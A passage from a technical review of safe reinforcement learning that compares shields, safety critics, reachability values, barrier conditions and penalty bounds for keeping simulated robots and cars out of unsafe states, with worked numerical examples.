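Banerjee and colleagues compared the two versions on 13 simulated tasks with a planning horizon of five steps. In five tasks with fixed surroundings, neither version needed to intervene by the end. The other eight had moving obstacles. For these eight, the paper's text gives an average of 24.7 interventions per episode for the dynamic shield and 124.1 for the original. However, the figures in its results table average 21.3 and 90.4, which matches the 76% reduction reported elsewhere in the paper.

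The hardest task puts the goal inside two thick, rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. In one version, the original shield intervened 239.8 times per episode and the agent ended with a return (total reward) of −0.9. The dynamic shield intervened 24.2 times, and the agent's return was 13.0. Early in training, the original shield pushed the agent back whenever it tried to enter the first opening, and most of these agents never learned to get through. However, in a task where a car has to climb a hill, the return was slightly higher with the original shield (85.1 against 81.2).

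Both versions need a perfect, deterministic model, so these results don't show how either would perform with a learned one. To support them, a learned model would have to reliably predict what happens when the agent takes one action and then follows the backup policy.

### Putting a margin around the prediction

Because a learned model can be wrong, the monitor can check a range of possible futures. One way to get this range is with an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the agent's experience. Suppose five models of a car estimate its braking at 4, 4.5, 5, 5.2 and 5.5 m/s². Their predicted stopping distances from 10 m/s run from 9.1 to 12.5 metres. A cautious monitor uses 12.5, and as the models come to agree, it can let the car get closer to an obstacle. However, models trained only on dry roads may agree closely about a wet road and all be wrong.

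A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts both a mean and a variance, with larger variance where data are scarce. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* combines this with model predictive shielding. The shield predicts the state after the agent's next action and then after each of up to N steps of the backup policy. It surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid meant to contain the true state with very high probability. The agent may take its action only if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region and the last lies inside a smaller region where the backup policy can keep the system indefinitely.

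Suppose the model predicts that the car will stop half a metre short of the obstacle. Limiting the risk of a collision to one in 10,000 requires a margin of about 3.7 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the stopping point is 0.1 metres, the required margin is 0.37 metres, and the shield allows the action. If it is 0.2 metres, the required margin is 0.74 metres, and the shield brakes.

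The ellipsoids also avoid the need for many simulations. To verify by sampling, with 99% confidence, that a risk is at most one in 10,000, a shield would have to simulate about 46,000 futures and find no violation in any of them. A good backup policy can also keep the uncertainty from growing forever, because it corrects deviations as they arise. If it removes 20% of the deviation at each step, errors of at most e per step can never add up to more than e/(1 − 0.8), or 5e.

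In ten simulated control tasks, the shielded agents had some violations early on, before the Gaussian processes had enough data, but none at the end of training. Safety greatly reduced the score in a task that required a cart to move while balancing a pole. The shielded agent scored 30.7, while an agent trained with an ordinary safety constraint scored 152 and stayed safe in 98% of episodes.

On *Hopper*, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield achieved perfect safety and a return of 1,000, but it intervened at all 1,000 steps, so the learned policy never acted. The robot collected the reward for staying upright. The backup policy could guarantee safety only in a small region around one posture, so the shield could not confirm that hopping was safe.

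RAMPS (*Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder, linear model and explicitly allows for its errors. The model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus a constant. In one version, it works directly on measurements such as joint angles. In another, a neural network first converts these measurements into a larger set of features, known as a Koopman representation, whose changes are closer to linear.

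The shield then applies a barrier condition, a rule that limits how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe region. If h₀ is the current distance to an edge, the predicted distance after j steps must satisfy

hⱼ ≥ λʲh₀ + Eⱼ.

The number λ, at most 1, sets how much of the distance must remain after each step. Eⱼ is the largest error that could have built up by step j, calculated as in the table for the car, where E₅ would be 0.30 metres and E₂₀ 1.95 metres. Among the action sequences that satisfy the condition, the shield picks the one whose first action is closest to what the agent proposed. It uses the longest horizon for which such a sequence exists, up to five steps.

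Looking more than one step ahead matters here even when the hazard is near. In Ambadkar and colleagues' pendulum example, a push changes the speed at the next step but the angle only at the step after that, so a one-step check on the angle would give the same result for every push.

The table shows the average number of violations during training in five simulated tasks. PPO and SAC are standard learning algorithms, and SPICE is an earlier shield that also learns its model.

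| Method | Pendulum | Hopper | Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three constraint-based methods without a shield | 91 | 620 | 122 | 1,221 | 172 |
| SPICE, Koopman model | 87 | 459 | 169 | failed | failed |
| RAMPS, plain linear model, PPO | 69 | 193 | 7 | 162 | 137 |
| RAMPS, Koopman model, PPO | 53 | 172 | 26 | 111 | 154 |
| RAMPS, Koopman model, SAC | 25 | 49 | 21 | 242 | 11 |

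The humanoid's state consists of 348 numbers, far too many for a shield that stores every state separately. But the humanoid results are harder to interpret than the others. With PPO, RAMPS was only a little better than the best method without a shield, and the results varied widely between runs. Most of the improvement came with SAC, which the constraint-based methods did not use.

When Ambadkar and colleagues removed the error allowance, violations continued throughout training, whatever the other settings. The allowance explains why the plain linear model had the fewest violations in the cheetah task. The linear model made larger errors, so the shield kept the agent further from danger, and the agent earned less reward.

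### Learning the backup policy too

Model predictive shielding and its Gaussian-process version start with a hand-designed backup policy. Braking is an obvious choice for a car, but there is no obvious equivalent for a submarine in *Seaquest* that is low on oxygen and surrounded by sharks. RECREG, by Goodall and Belardinelli, learns a backup policy alongside the agent's main one. Approximate model-based shielding does this too, but RECREG also checks whether the backup policy could keep the agent safe after the proposed action. In the example of the car at 15 metres, RECREG would not intervene yet even if the main policy would brake too late, as long as the backup policy could still stop the car in time.

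The backup policy's only objective is to minimise the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. Ordinary discounting would give later accidents less weight, so RECREG penalises every violation equally, however late it occurs.

Its safety rules can also depend on the past. One rule for *Seaquest* says that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A single image of the game does not show how long the diver has been on board, so no label on the image alone could mark the violation. In its basic form, RECREG adds a small state machine, in this case one with 31 states, that keeps count. The combination of game state and count is then an ordinary state that the designer can label as unsafe. (The Atari version leaves the counting to the world model's memory.)

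RECREG can check an action in three ways, depending on what the designer knows:

- **With known transition probabilities**, it calculates the risk directly.
- **With unknown probabilities**, it estimates them by counting what has followed each action, then calculates the risk over a finite horizon.
- **Without a dynamics model**, it learns the risk of each action directly from experience.

RECREG limits the risk that builds up over an episode by setting a risk threshold for each step, with the thresholds adding up to no more than the total allowed. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that this keeps the whole episode within the limit whatever the main policy does, if the checks are correct and the backup policy meets the limit from the start. Splitting the total equally is simple but strict, since a 5% limit over 100 steps leaves each step only 0.05%. A less wasteful method deducts only the immediate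 risk of each action and carries the rest of the allowance forward.

Over ten training runs in small simulated worlds, RECREG met its safety target in almost every case, with most exceptions in the larger worlds. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared it with the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which divides a risk allowance among the possible next states. RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with a 99% safety target. Each shield fell slightly short of the target in one task. But both had the true probabilities, so the comparison tests how they manage risk, not how well they learn a model.

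A version that uses DreamerV3 learns from images, which is harder. In *Seaquest*, over five runs, it scored higher than approximate model-based shielding and kept the violation rate low. One of the two rules tested matches good play so closely that DreamerV3 had few violations even without a shield. The other, the 30-step diver rule, is a more informative test because an agent has less reason to follow it to raise its score.

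### What is left of the guarantee when the model is wrong

All these safety guarantees hold only if the model's error stays within a stated bound, and that bound must itself be established.

RAMPS takes it from data. The designer tests the model on N transitions that it has not seen and sets the bound so that, for example, 99% of the observed errors fall below it. Ambadkar and colleagues then prove that a new error exceeds the bound with a probability of at most

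δ = 1 − q + 1/(2N)^(1/3) + 1/(4 × 2^(1/3) × N^(2/3)),

where q is the chosen share, here 0.99. Over K steps, the system stays safe with a probability of at least 1 − Kδ. With 10,000 test transitions, δ is about 0.047, so after 22 steps the guaranteed probability has fallen to zero. Even with unlimited data, δ would be 0.01 and the guarantee would run out at 100 steps. The shield did far better than this in the experiments, but the theorem does not explain why.

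The proof also assumes that the errors are independent samples from one distribution. But a learning agent changes its policy and moves into new states, where the model may be worse than it was on the test data. The shield must also find an acceptable sequence of actions at every step. It did so more than 98% of the time, but at a failure rate of 2%, a 1,000-step episode would contain 20 steps where the guarantee did not apply.

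The version of RECREG that counts transitions has a stricter requirement, that the model's error in each state be no more than the step's risk threshold divided by the horizon. With a threshold of 0.05% and a horizon of 20 steps, that is 0.0025%. The theorem requires a number of visits to each state-action pair that grows with the inverse square of this figure, which is 1.6 billion before other factors. In practice, therefore, the evidence that RECREG is safe with a learned model comes from its test results.

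The Gaussian-process shield assumes that its predictions follow a bell curve. The paper tests this assumption, on which the shield's ellipsoids depend, against 5,000 sampled futures. In the obstacle-avoidance tasks, the samples failed the test at every step from the twelfth to the twentieth. With so many samples, the test can detect departures too small to matter, and the paper concludes that the approximation is good enough. Still, the approximation was weakest in these tasks at the far end of the horizon, where the shield has to confirm that the system has reached safety.

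This shield has one protection that does not depend on the learned model. The agent starts inside a region where the backup policy is already known to work, so a bad prediction does no harm while the agent remains there. However, the designers used the equations of the simulated system to find that region. Without such equations, a designer must either find the region another way or accept some accidents while the model is learning.

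## How can nearness to danger be measured?

A monitor has to turn its predictions into a judgement of how close the agent is to danger, whether it uses an emulator, a formal model or a learned one. Designers use several measures of closeness, which can give conflicting results for the same state.

Suppose two cars are each 15 metres from a stationary obstacle. One travels at 10 m/s and the other at 20 m/s, and both can brake at 5 m/s². The slow car needs 10 metres to stop, but the fast car needs 40, so it is already in an irrecoverable state and will hit the obstacle at about 15.8 m/s even under full braking. The table compares the two cars on four measures, where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the braking rate.

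| Measure | Calculation for a car | Slow car | Fast car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical distance | d | 15 m | 15 m |
| Steps to the nearest unsafe state, at constant speed | d ÷ (0.1 × v), rounded up | 15 | 8 |
| Probability of a future violation, under full braking | chance of a collision | 0% | 100% |
| Smallest margin that the best actions can preserve | d − v²/(2b) | +5 m | −25 m |

### Distance and time

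Physical distance is the easiest measure to obtain. If U is the set of unsafe states, the distance from state s is

d(s) = min ‖s − u‖ over all u in U.

Calculating the distance to a hazard requires only a sensor reading and a map of the hazards, not a prediction. In *SAMBA* (Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues, 2020), the agent learns under a limit on its safety cost, and the cost of each state and action depends on the distance to an unsafe region.

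Distance ignores motion, so two cars equally far from an obstacle get the same score even if one is driving towards it and the other away. It also ignores whether the agent can reach the hazard. A robot behind a solid barrier may be 10 centimetres from a drop and in no danger. Some unsafe states, such as a submarine running out of oxygen, have no location, so physical distance can't measure how near the agent is to them.

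Counting the steps until danger takes speed into account. The count is the smallest k for which the state k steps from now, sₖ, is unsafe. Fear models, which penalise an agent for coming within a set number of steps of a catastrophe, rely on a learned version of this count. The count depends on what the agent is assumed to do in the meantime, and the counts in the table are based on both cars holding their speed.

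Even so, two states can be the same number of steps from danger without being equally dangerous. With steps of 0.1 s, a car at 10 m/s that is 15 metres from an obstacle and a car at 20 m/s that is 30 metres away are both 15 steps from it, but only the slower one can stop in time. A car with braking deceleration b must start braking when it is v/(2b) seconds from the obstacle at its current speed v. If b is 5 m/s², that is 10 steps at 10 m/s and 20 steps at 20 m/s. An alarm set at 10 steps is therefore too late for the faster car, while one set at 20 goes off earlier than the slower car needs.

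Other assumptions about the agent's behaviour cause different problems. If the monitor counts the fewest steps in which any actions could reach danger, a robot walking along a ledge is always one step away, however steadily it walks. If the monitor counts the steps the agent's own policy would take to reach danger, the count is infinite whenever the policy stays safe, so a trip that came close to danger gets the same count as one that didn't.

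### Learning the probability of a violation

A monitor with a known model can calculate the probability of a violation by working backwards from the end of the horizon. A safety critic learns a similar quantity from experience. Let Q(s, a) be the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Let c(s) be 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise.

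If s is already unsafe, the probability is 1. If it is not, any violation must come later, so the probability equals the average of Q over the possible next states s′ and next actions a′. Written as one equation:

Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) × E[Q(s′, a′)]

The factor (1 − c(s)) stops the calculation at the first violation, so the total can never exceed 1. Safety critics usually add a discount factor γ, separate from the one that the agent applies to its rewards:

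Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

The critic is a neural network, and the equation provides its training targets. For each recorded transition, the target is 1 if the state was unsafe, and otherwise γ times the critic's current estimate for the next state and action. Training moves the estimate a little towards the target. If an agent repeatedly goes down a corridor that ends in a crash, the critic learns the value 1 for the crash, then γ for the step before it, then γ² for the step before that.

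With a discount factor γ, a violation that is certain to occur k steps ahead scores γᵏ. If γ = 0.6, a violation five steps away scores 0.6⁵, or about 8% of the score for an immediate one. The discount acts as a soft horizon because a violation's weight fades with each step instead of dropping to zero after a fixed number of steps.

| Safety discount | 1 step away | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
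|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| 0.85 | 85% | 44% | 20% | 3.9% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Under this discounting, the risk threshold sets a hard limit on how many steps ahead the critic can flag a crash. With a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 10%, a crash that is certain to happen in seven steps scores only 8%, so the critic doesn't flag it. The slow car needs 20 steps to stop, so the critic would need a discount of at least about 0.89 to flag a certain crash that far ahead at the same threshold.

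A discount close to 1 also has a drawback, because it narrows the gap between the scores of ordinary and dangerous states. Suppose an agent in an ordinary state faces a 2% chance of an accident at every step. With a discount of 0.6, that state scores about 3%, far below the 60% of a state one step from a certain crash. With a discount of 0.99, the scores are 66% and 99%, and a small error in the network could make the two hard to tell apart. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found this effect when they plotted their critics for simulated navigation tasks. As they raised the discount, the predicted danger first extended further from the walls, which gave earlier warning, and then "bled" across the whole map.

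The discounted score also combines how likely a violation is with how soon it would come. With a discount of 0.7, a score of 17% can mean a certain violation five steps away or a 24% chance of one at the next step. The agent may have time to escape in the first case but has to act at once in the second.

### Two safety critics from 2020

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a critic in a setting where failures did no harm and then used it to protect the agent while it learned a harder task. Their method, SQRL, removes every action that scores above the risk threshold and lets the policy choose among the others. If no action passes, the agent takes the lowest-scoring one. The default discount was 0.7 and the threshold 10%.

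All three test environments were simulated. In one, an agent had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits with a narrow bridge between them, and it fell into the lava in about 1% of episodes. It went round the pits when the threshold was 5% and crossed the bridge when the threshold was 20%. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 m/s learned to walk at 0.4 m/s while falling about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as a robot trained without a critic. A robotic hand rotating a cube dropped it least often with SQRL but became better at the task without a critic.

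The probability of a violation depends on what the agent will do next. Early in training, reckless actions often follow a cautious one, so the critic may learn that the cautious action is dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues designed SQRL to avoid this by estimating risk on the assumption that the critic will also screen later actions. In their implementation, however, the training targets use unscreened actions, because the critic at first overestimated risk so much that it rejected most safe actions.

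Their safety proof assumes that the critic is perfect and that from every state that is not unsafe, some action can lead to another such state. In a deterministic world, the second assumption rules out irrecoverable states, because the agent could always step from one safe state to the next, so the proof does not cover the fast car.

Recovery RL trains its critic with the same equation but hands control to a separate recovery policy when the score of a proposed action is too high. Before the agent starts learning, Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic on recorded accidents that they caused deliberately, for example by steering a simulated robot into the nearest wall. They tested the method on six simulated tasks and on a real surgical robot that used camera images to move its arm past obstacles. In every task, Recovery RL had more successes per violation than the earlier methods they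 compared it with.

Some violations still occurred despite the critic's probability estimates. In a simulated maze, between 83% and 86% of them happened after the recovery policy had taken over, as did more than 95% of those in a task where a robot had to remove one block without toppling others. The critic had predicted these accidents, but the recovery policy could not prevent them. On the real robot, the critic missed every violation, since none happened while the recovery policy was in control.

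Thananjeyan and colleagues note that if the critic flags danger too late, the resulting accident still counts against the recovery policy. Their settings make late alarms likely. In the maze, the discount was 0.5 and the threshold 15%, so a certain collision three steps away scored 12.5% and raised no alarm. They chose the settings that worked best in tests, which suggests that the critic could distinguish safe places from dangerous ones only with a short soft horizon.

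### Reading danger from the agent's own expectations

A monitor can also learn the probability of a violation by comparing complete episodes that ended well with ones that ended badly. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) does this for agents that choose actions by estimating the future reward of each one. Its monitor reads only those estimates and does not observe the environment. If the estimates follow a pattern that has preceded violations before, another may be coming.

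SMARLA first groups similar states. For each state, it divides the estimate for each action by a bucket size and rounds up, then groups states whose results match for every action. With a bucket size of 0.2, for example, estimates of 3.12 and 3.18 fall in the same bucket. In the Cart-Pole task below, this reduced about 425,000 recorded states to 1,659 groups. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates the probability of a violation from the groups the agent has visited so far in the episode. SMARLA predicts a violation when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around this probability reaches 50%.

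Zolfagharian and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks, with 1,000 new episodes of each. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and leaving the track is a violation. In Mountain-Car, a weak car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley and must not cross the left edge. In Highway Driving, a car must avoid other traffic for 30 steps.

| Task | Violations predicted | Average warning | False alarms |
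|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | about 104 steps | 11 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | about 74 steps | 2 |
| Highway Driving | 40 of 59 | about 3 steps | 46 |

In the two simple tasks, the warnings came early and were nearly always right. On the highway, SMARLA missed a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. The designer can trade warning time for accuracy by waiting until the lower end of the confidence interval passes 50%. In Cart-Pole, this removed all 11 false alarms and still left about 83 steps of warning, but on the highway it removed only 8 of the 46 false alarms.

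The long warnings in the simple tasks also have limited meaning, because a predicted violation may not be close. A cart that will leave the track in 104 steps is probably easy to save, but a car three steps from a collision may be impossible to save. The predicted probability of a violation is high in both cases because it describes only what the agent will do.

### The margin that the best actions can preserve

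Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, measures what the agent could do. The designer supplies a margin function g(s), which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the cars, g can be the distance to the obstacle, with any distance past it counting as negative. The reachability value is the smallest margin that will occur in the future if the agent acts as well as possible:

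V(s) = max over all sequences of actions of (min over all future steps t of g(sₜ))

The slow car's best option is to brake now, and its margin never falls below 5 metres, so V = +5. If the fast car could pass through the obstacle, it would stop 25 metres beyond it, so V = −25. The sign of V shows whether the state is recoverable, and its size shows by what margin. Of the four measures, only this one separates the recoverable car from the unrecoverable one without assuming a particular policy.

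The value also satisfies an equation that looks only one step ahead. The worst margin in the future is either the present one or the worst that follows the best action:

V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

The classical method calculates the value on a grid of every combination of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a car described by its position and speed needs 10,000 points, while a system with six variables needs a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) gives this growth as the reason for learning the value instead of calculating it.

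Unfortunately, the equation is a poor teacher. Suppose a car is parked 5 metres from the obstacle and a learner begins by guessing V = −100 for every state. The equation gives min{5, −100} = −100, which agrees with the guess, so the learner never corrects it. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with the discounted safety Bellman equation:

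V(s) = (1 − γ) × g(s) + γ × min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

With γ = 0.9, the first update changes the parked car's value from −100 to 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89.5, and the next to about −80. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, a property called contraction, so the value approaches the correct value of 5 from any starting estimate.

Discounting can make a situation look safer than it is. One can read the discount factor γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. The discounted value is then the smallest margin up to the end of the episode, averaged over all the moments when the episode might end. This average includes endings that come before a crash, and their margins are larger because they leave the crash out.

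| Discount | Slow car | Fast car |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | +5.0 m | −25.0 m |
| 0.99 | +5.7 m | −20.0 m |
| 0.95 | +7.9 m | −6.9 m |
| 0.9 | +9.8 m | +1.2 m |

With a discount of 0.9, the fast car has a positive value even though it cannot avoid the collision. Designers therefore usually raise the discount towards 1 during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also criticises some discounted equations for changing what the value means in order to gain a contraction. It proposes an equation that keeps the boundary between positive and negative values in the right place. In its numerical experiments, that boundary closely matched the one from classical reachability analysis.

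Another weakness is that each update passes information back only one step, so it takes many updates before a fall affects the rating of the stumble that caused it. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the worst safety signal over a stretch of recorded experience. The length of the stretch is random, averaging 100 steps in the main setting, and the method only sometimes adds the learned estimate of what comes afterwards. In tests on simulated and real humanoid robots, this gave more accurate boundaries and margins than one-step updates. However, the critic rates safety under a given policy rather than under the best available actions, so a low rating may mean only that the policy is bad at recovering.

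The value can also allow for errors in the model. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the value in which an imaginary opponent chooses the worst disturbance after each action. If the brakes may deliver as little as 4 m/s², the slow car's guaranteed margin falls from 5 metres to 2.5. Its method learns this safety value together with the value of the task, and agents trained this way on simulated control tasks had almost no violations at test time.

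Random transitions are harder to handle because the equation in that paper averages the value over the possible next states. If an action leads to a margin of 5 metres nine times in ten and −25 metres otherwise, the average is +2 metres, so the action counts as safe even though it causes a crash one time in ten.

Even in a predictable world, the margin is silent on whether the agent can do its job. A car that parks 5 metres from the obstacle keeps its margin for ever. Reach-avoid values add a goal. So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, write this value as

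V(s) = min over arrival times T of max{ g(s_T), max over t ≤ T of h(sₜ) },

where g is now positive outside the goal and h is positive in unsafe states. A value of zero or less means that the agent reaches the goal at some time T without a violation on the way.

The margin also takes more design work than the other measures. The reachability value needs a number that varies sensibly between safe and unsafe, whereas a safety critic needs only a label that marks a collision. Distance in metres works for a car, but for a robot that can both fall over and hit something, the designer has to put tilt and distance on a common scale, and the size of V then partly reflects that choice. Learning V also takes many samples, which *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes as a problem when the agent has to be safe while it learns.

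### Limiting how fast the agent approaches danger

A positive margin leaves open how quickly the agent may use it up. A shield could let the slow car hold its speed until the margin is almost zero and then brake with full force. The barrier condition that RAMPS uses leads to gentler behaviour. For a single step, and without the allowance for model error, the agent may take only actions that satisfy

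h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state),

where h, the control barrier function, is positive in the region where the agent should stay, and α, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of its remaining margin that the agent may use up in one step. With α = 1, the condition only forbids the agent to go below zero. With smaller values, the agent has to slow its approach earlier.

Let h be the slow car's distance to the obstacle minus its stopping distance. Suppose h starts at 5 metres and α is 0.2. At a constant 10 m/s, one step reduces h by 1 metre.

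| Step | Margin before | Lowest margin allowed after | Margin if the car holds its speed | Braking required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 m | 4.00 m | 4.00 m | none |
| 2 | 4.00 m | 3.20 m | 3.00 m | 1.0 m/s² |
| 3 | 3.20 m | 2.56 m | 2.21 m | 1.7 m/s² |

The car may hold its speed on the first step, but it has to brake lightly on the second and a little harder on the third. If it always uses all the margin it is allowed, the margin shrinks by a fifth at each step and never reaches zero. For the fast car, h is −25 metres, and the condition requires at least −20 at the next step. Full braking only keeps the margin at −25, so no action meets the condition.

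The condition does not guarantee safety if the function h ignores the stopping distance, as plain distance does. With plain distance as h, the slow car may hold its speed until it is 4 metres from the obstacle, because until then the 1 metre it moves in each step is no more than a fifth of the remaining distance. At 4 metres the condition allows a movement of 0.8 metres, but even under full braking the car covers 0.975 metres. No action satisfies the condition, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7.7 m/s.

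A formula gives that distance for the car. There is no such formula for the moment when a walking robot's stumble becomes a fall, so researchers try to learn h from data.

### A receding-horizon safety critic for a walking robot

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, October 2026) combines a count of steps, a probability and a barrier condition in one critic. The horizon is "receding" because it moves forward with the robot, so the critic always covers the next H steps.

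Each state in the recorded training runs is labelled "unsafe" if the robot falls or otherwise fails within the next H steps, and "safe" if it does not. The weight of an unsafe label is multiplied by 0.95 for each step between the state and the failure, because the link between a state and a distant fall is less certain. The critic learns to predict the label. One additional training term penalises scores that fall too fast between safe states, as in a barrier function, and another discourages abrupt changes in the score when the robot's state changes only slightly.

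Failures become rare as the robot improves, and a critic trained only on recent experience might forget them. Ju and colleagues therefore store safe and unsafe examples separately and draw 80% of each training batch from the unsafe ones. They also train five critics and average the most pessimistic predictions.

The shield uses a version of the critic that scores a state and an action together. If the score fails the barrier condition, the shield makes the smallest change to the action that should correct the shortfall. It calculates this change from the critic's slope, which is how much the score rises for a given change in the action. If raising a motor command by 1 would raise the score by 0.5, and the score is 0.1 too low, the shield raises the command by 0.2. The calculation is one short formula and needs no search or simulation, but it assumes that the slope stays the same over the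 whole correction. When the five critics disagree, the formula makes a slightly smaller correction, so the shield is a little weaker in unfamiliar situations.

All tests used a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. It trained on flat ground with random variations in its physics, then faced random errors in its motor commands or sudden pushes on both flat and uneven ground. Without a shield, its success rate fell sharply even when command errors were rare. A shield based on an earlier type of learned barrier function helped, but the new shield did best overall, with its largest advantage on uneven ground.

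Ju and colleagues compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, was the most reliable. With one step the shield reacted too late to strong disturbances, while with 50 the critic was harder to train and often too cautious. (The paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5 without explaining the difference.)

They also compared the critic's predictions under pushes with those of SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting when a robot will fall.

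| Measure | Flat ground: new critic | Flat ground: SafeFall | Uneven ground: new critic | Uneven ground: SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average warning before a failure | 30 steps | 12 steps | 25 steps | 17 steps |
| Failures missed | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |

The new critic gave more warning and missed fewer failures, but raised over four times as many false alarms. The paper also reports that both methods classified only about 55% to 62% of episodes correctly, which is hard to reconcile with error rates this low.

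On flat ground, the average warning of 30 steps is longer than the 25-step horizon. Many alarms must therefore have come while the state would still have been labelled safe in the critic's training data. These early alarms were useful, since the robot did fail in these episodes, and they may come from the pessimistic averaging or from the barrier term, which makes the score decline gradually. But they also show that the score is not simply the probability of a failure within H steps, so a designer who sets a risk threshold on it has to test how much warning that threshold gives.

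## How large must a single penalty for entering danger be?

The simplest way to penalise an agent is to subtract a fixed amount from its reward when it enters an unsafe state. If the amount is too small, an agent that maximises its reward will accept accidents to get a higher score. Thomas and colleagues worked out an amount that is always enough, given some assumptions about the environment.

### The bound and its proof

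Thomas and colleagues turn every unsafe state into a trap. An agent that enters one stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. Ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An action counts as safe if it leads to a state that is neither unsafe nor irrecoverable. The value of an action is the total discounted reward that follows if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. Safe actions always have a higher value than unsafe ones if

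C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max,

where H* is the number of steps within which every irrecoverable state leads to an unsafe one.

The proof compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst result of a safe one:

1. After an unsafe action, the agent falls into the trap within H* steps. At best it earns r_max at each of those steps and −C at every step from then on. Its total is at most [r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*]/(1 − γ).
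2. After a safe action, the agent can stay out of the trap forever. It earns at least r_min per step, for a total of at least r_min/(1 − γ).
3. The safe action is better if the first total is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives the bound.

The argument requires a deterministic world, a finite H* and exact values, which an agent can calculate only if its dynamics model is accurate. (Strictly, the exponent should be H* + 1, because the unsafe action itself takes a step before the agent reaches the irrecoverable state. For H* = 100 and the rewards below, this raises the bound from 1.73 to 1.76.)

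### Why a slow accident needs a larger penalty

A single penalty of C/(1 − γ) on entering danger, after which the episode ends, is equivalent to a penalty of C per step forever, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the single penalty is 100 times C.

| H* | C per step, γ = 0.99 | Equivalent single penalty, γ = 0.99 | C per step, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 22 | 7.2 |
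| 40 | 0.49 | 49 | 67 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 | about 37,600 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,100 | about 8 × 10²² |

The required penalty grows with the delay between the point of no return and the accident, because the agent can keep collecting rewards during that time while discounting shrinks the later penalty. For a car with a top speed of 10 m/s, H* is about 20, and a single penalty of 22 is enough. For the submarine whose crew has an hour of air left, H* is 36,000, and with γ = 0.99 the bound on C has 158 digits.

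A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the single penalty required. With H* = 500, raising γ to 0.999 lowers the penalty from about 15,100 to about 650. As γ approaches 1, the penalty approaches 500, the most that the agent could earn before the accident.

The bound covers the worst case, so a smaller penalty often works. If a safe agent can earn 0.5 per step instead of 0, the required penalty for H* = 100 drops from 1.73 to about 0.37. If it can earn 0.9, no penalty is necessary. The penalty must be larger when safe steps have negative rewards, because an agent that loses 1 at every safe step will prefer a trap with a penalty of only 0.5.

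*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) derives a similar bound that doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, and shows how much the task reward affects the penalty needed. In its example, with γ = 0.6, a simplified satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the only reward is 1 for resting at the right height, any penalty above zero makes the best policy safe. If the satellite earns 1 whenever it is near that height, regardless of speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can earn rewards while already on its way to failure. If the reward discourages speed and the use of thrusters, the penalty has to be 136.

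### Training on imagined accidents

To use the bound, Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm called safe model-based policy optimisation (SMBPO). It looks ahead during training, but does not check the agent's actions before the agent takes them. After some initial random exploration, it repeats these steps:

1. The agent plays an episode with its current policy, and SMBPO stores what happened.
2. SMBPO retrains an ensemble of dynamics models on all the stored data.
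3. It recalculates C from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far.
4. Starting from stored states, it simulates the policy for H = 10 steps, picking one of the models at random for each step.
5. It trains the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% imagined experience, giving every unsafe state a value of −C/(1 − γ).

The agent can learn from a fall that happened only in a simulation. The horizon should be at least H*, which the designer does not know. If H* were 50 and the designer used 10 in the formula, C would be about six times too small. However, a longer horizon gives the model's errors more time to build up. Thomas and colleagues tried 5 and 10 steps and found that 10 worked slightly better.

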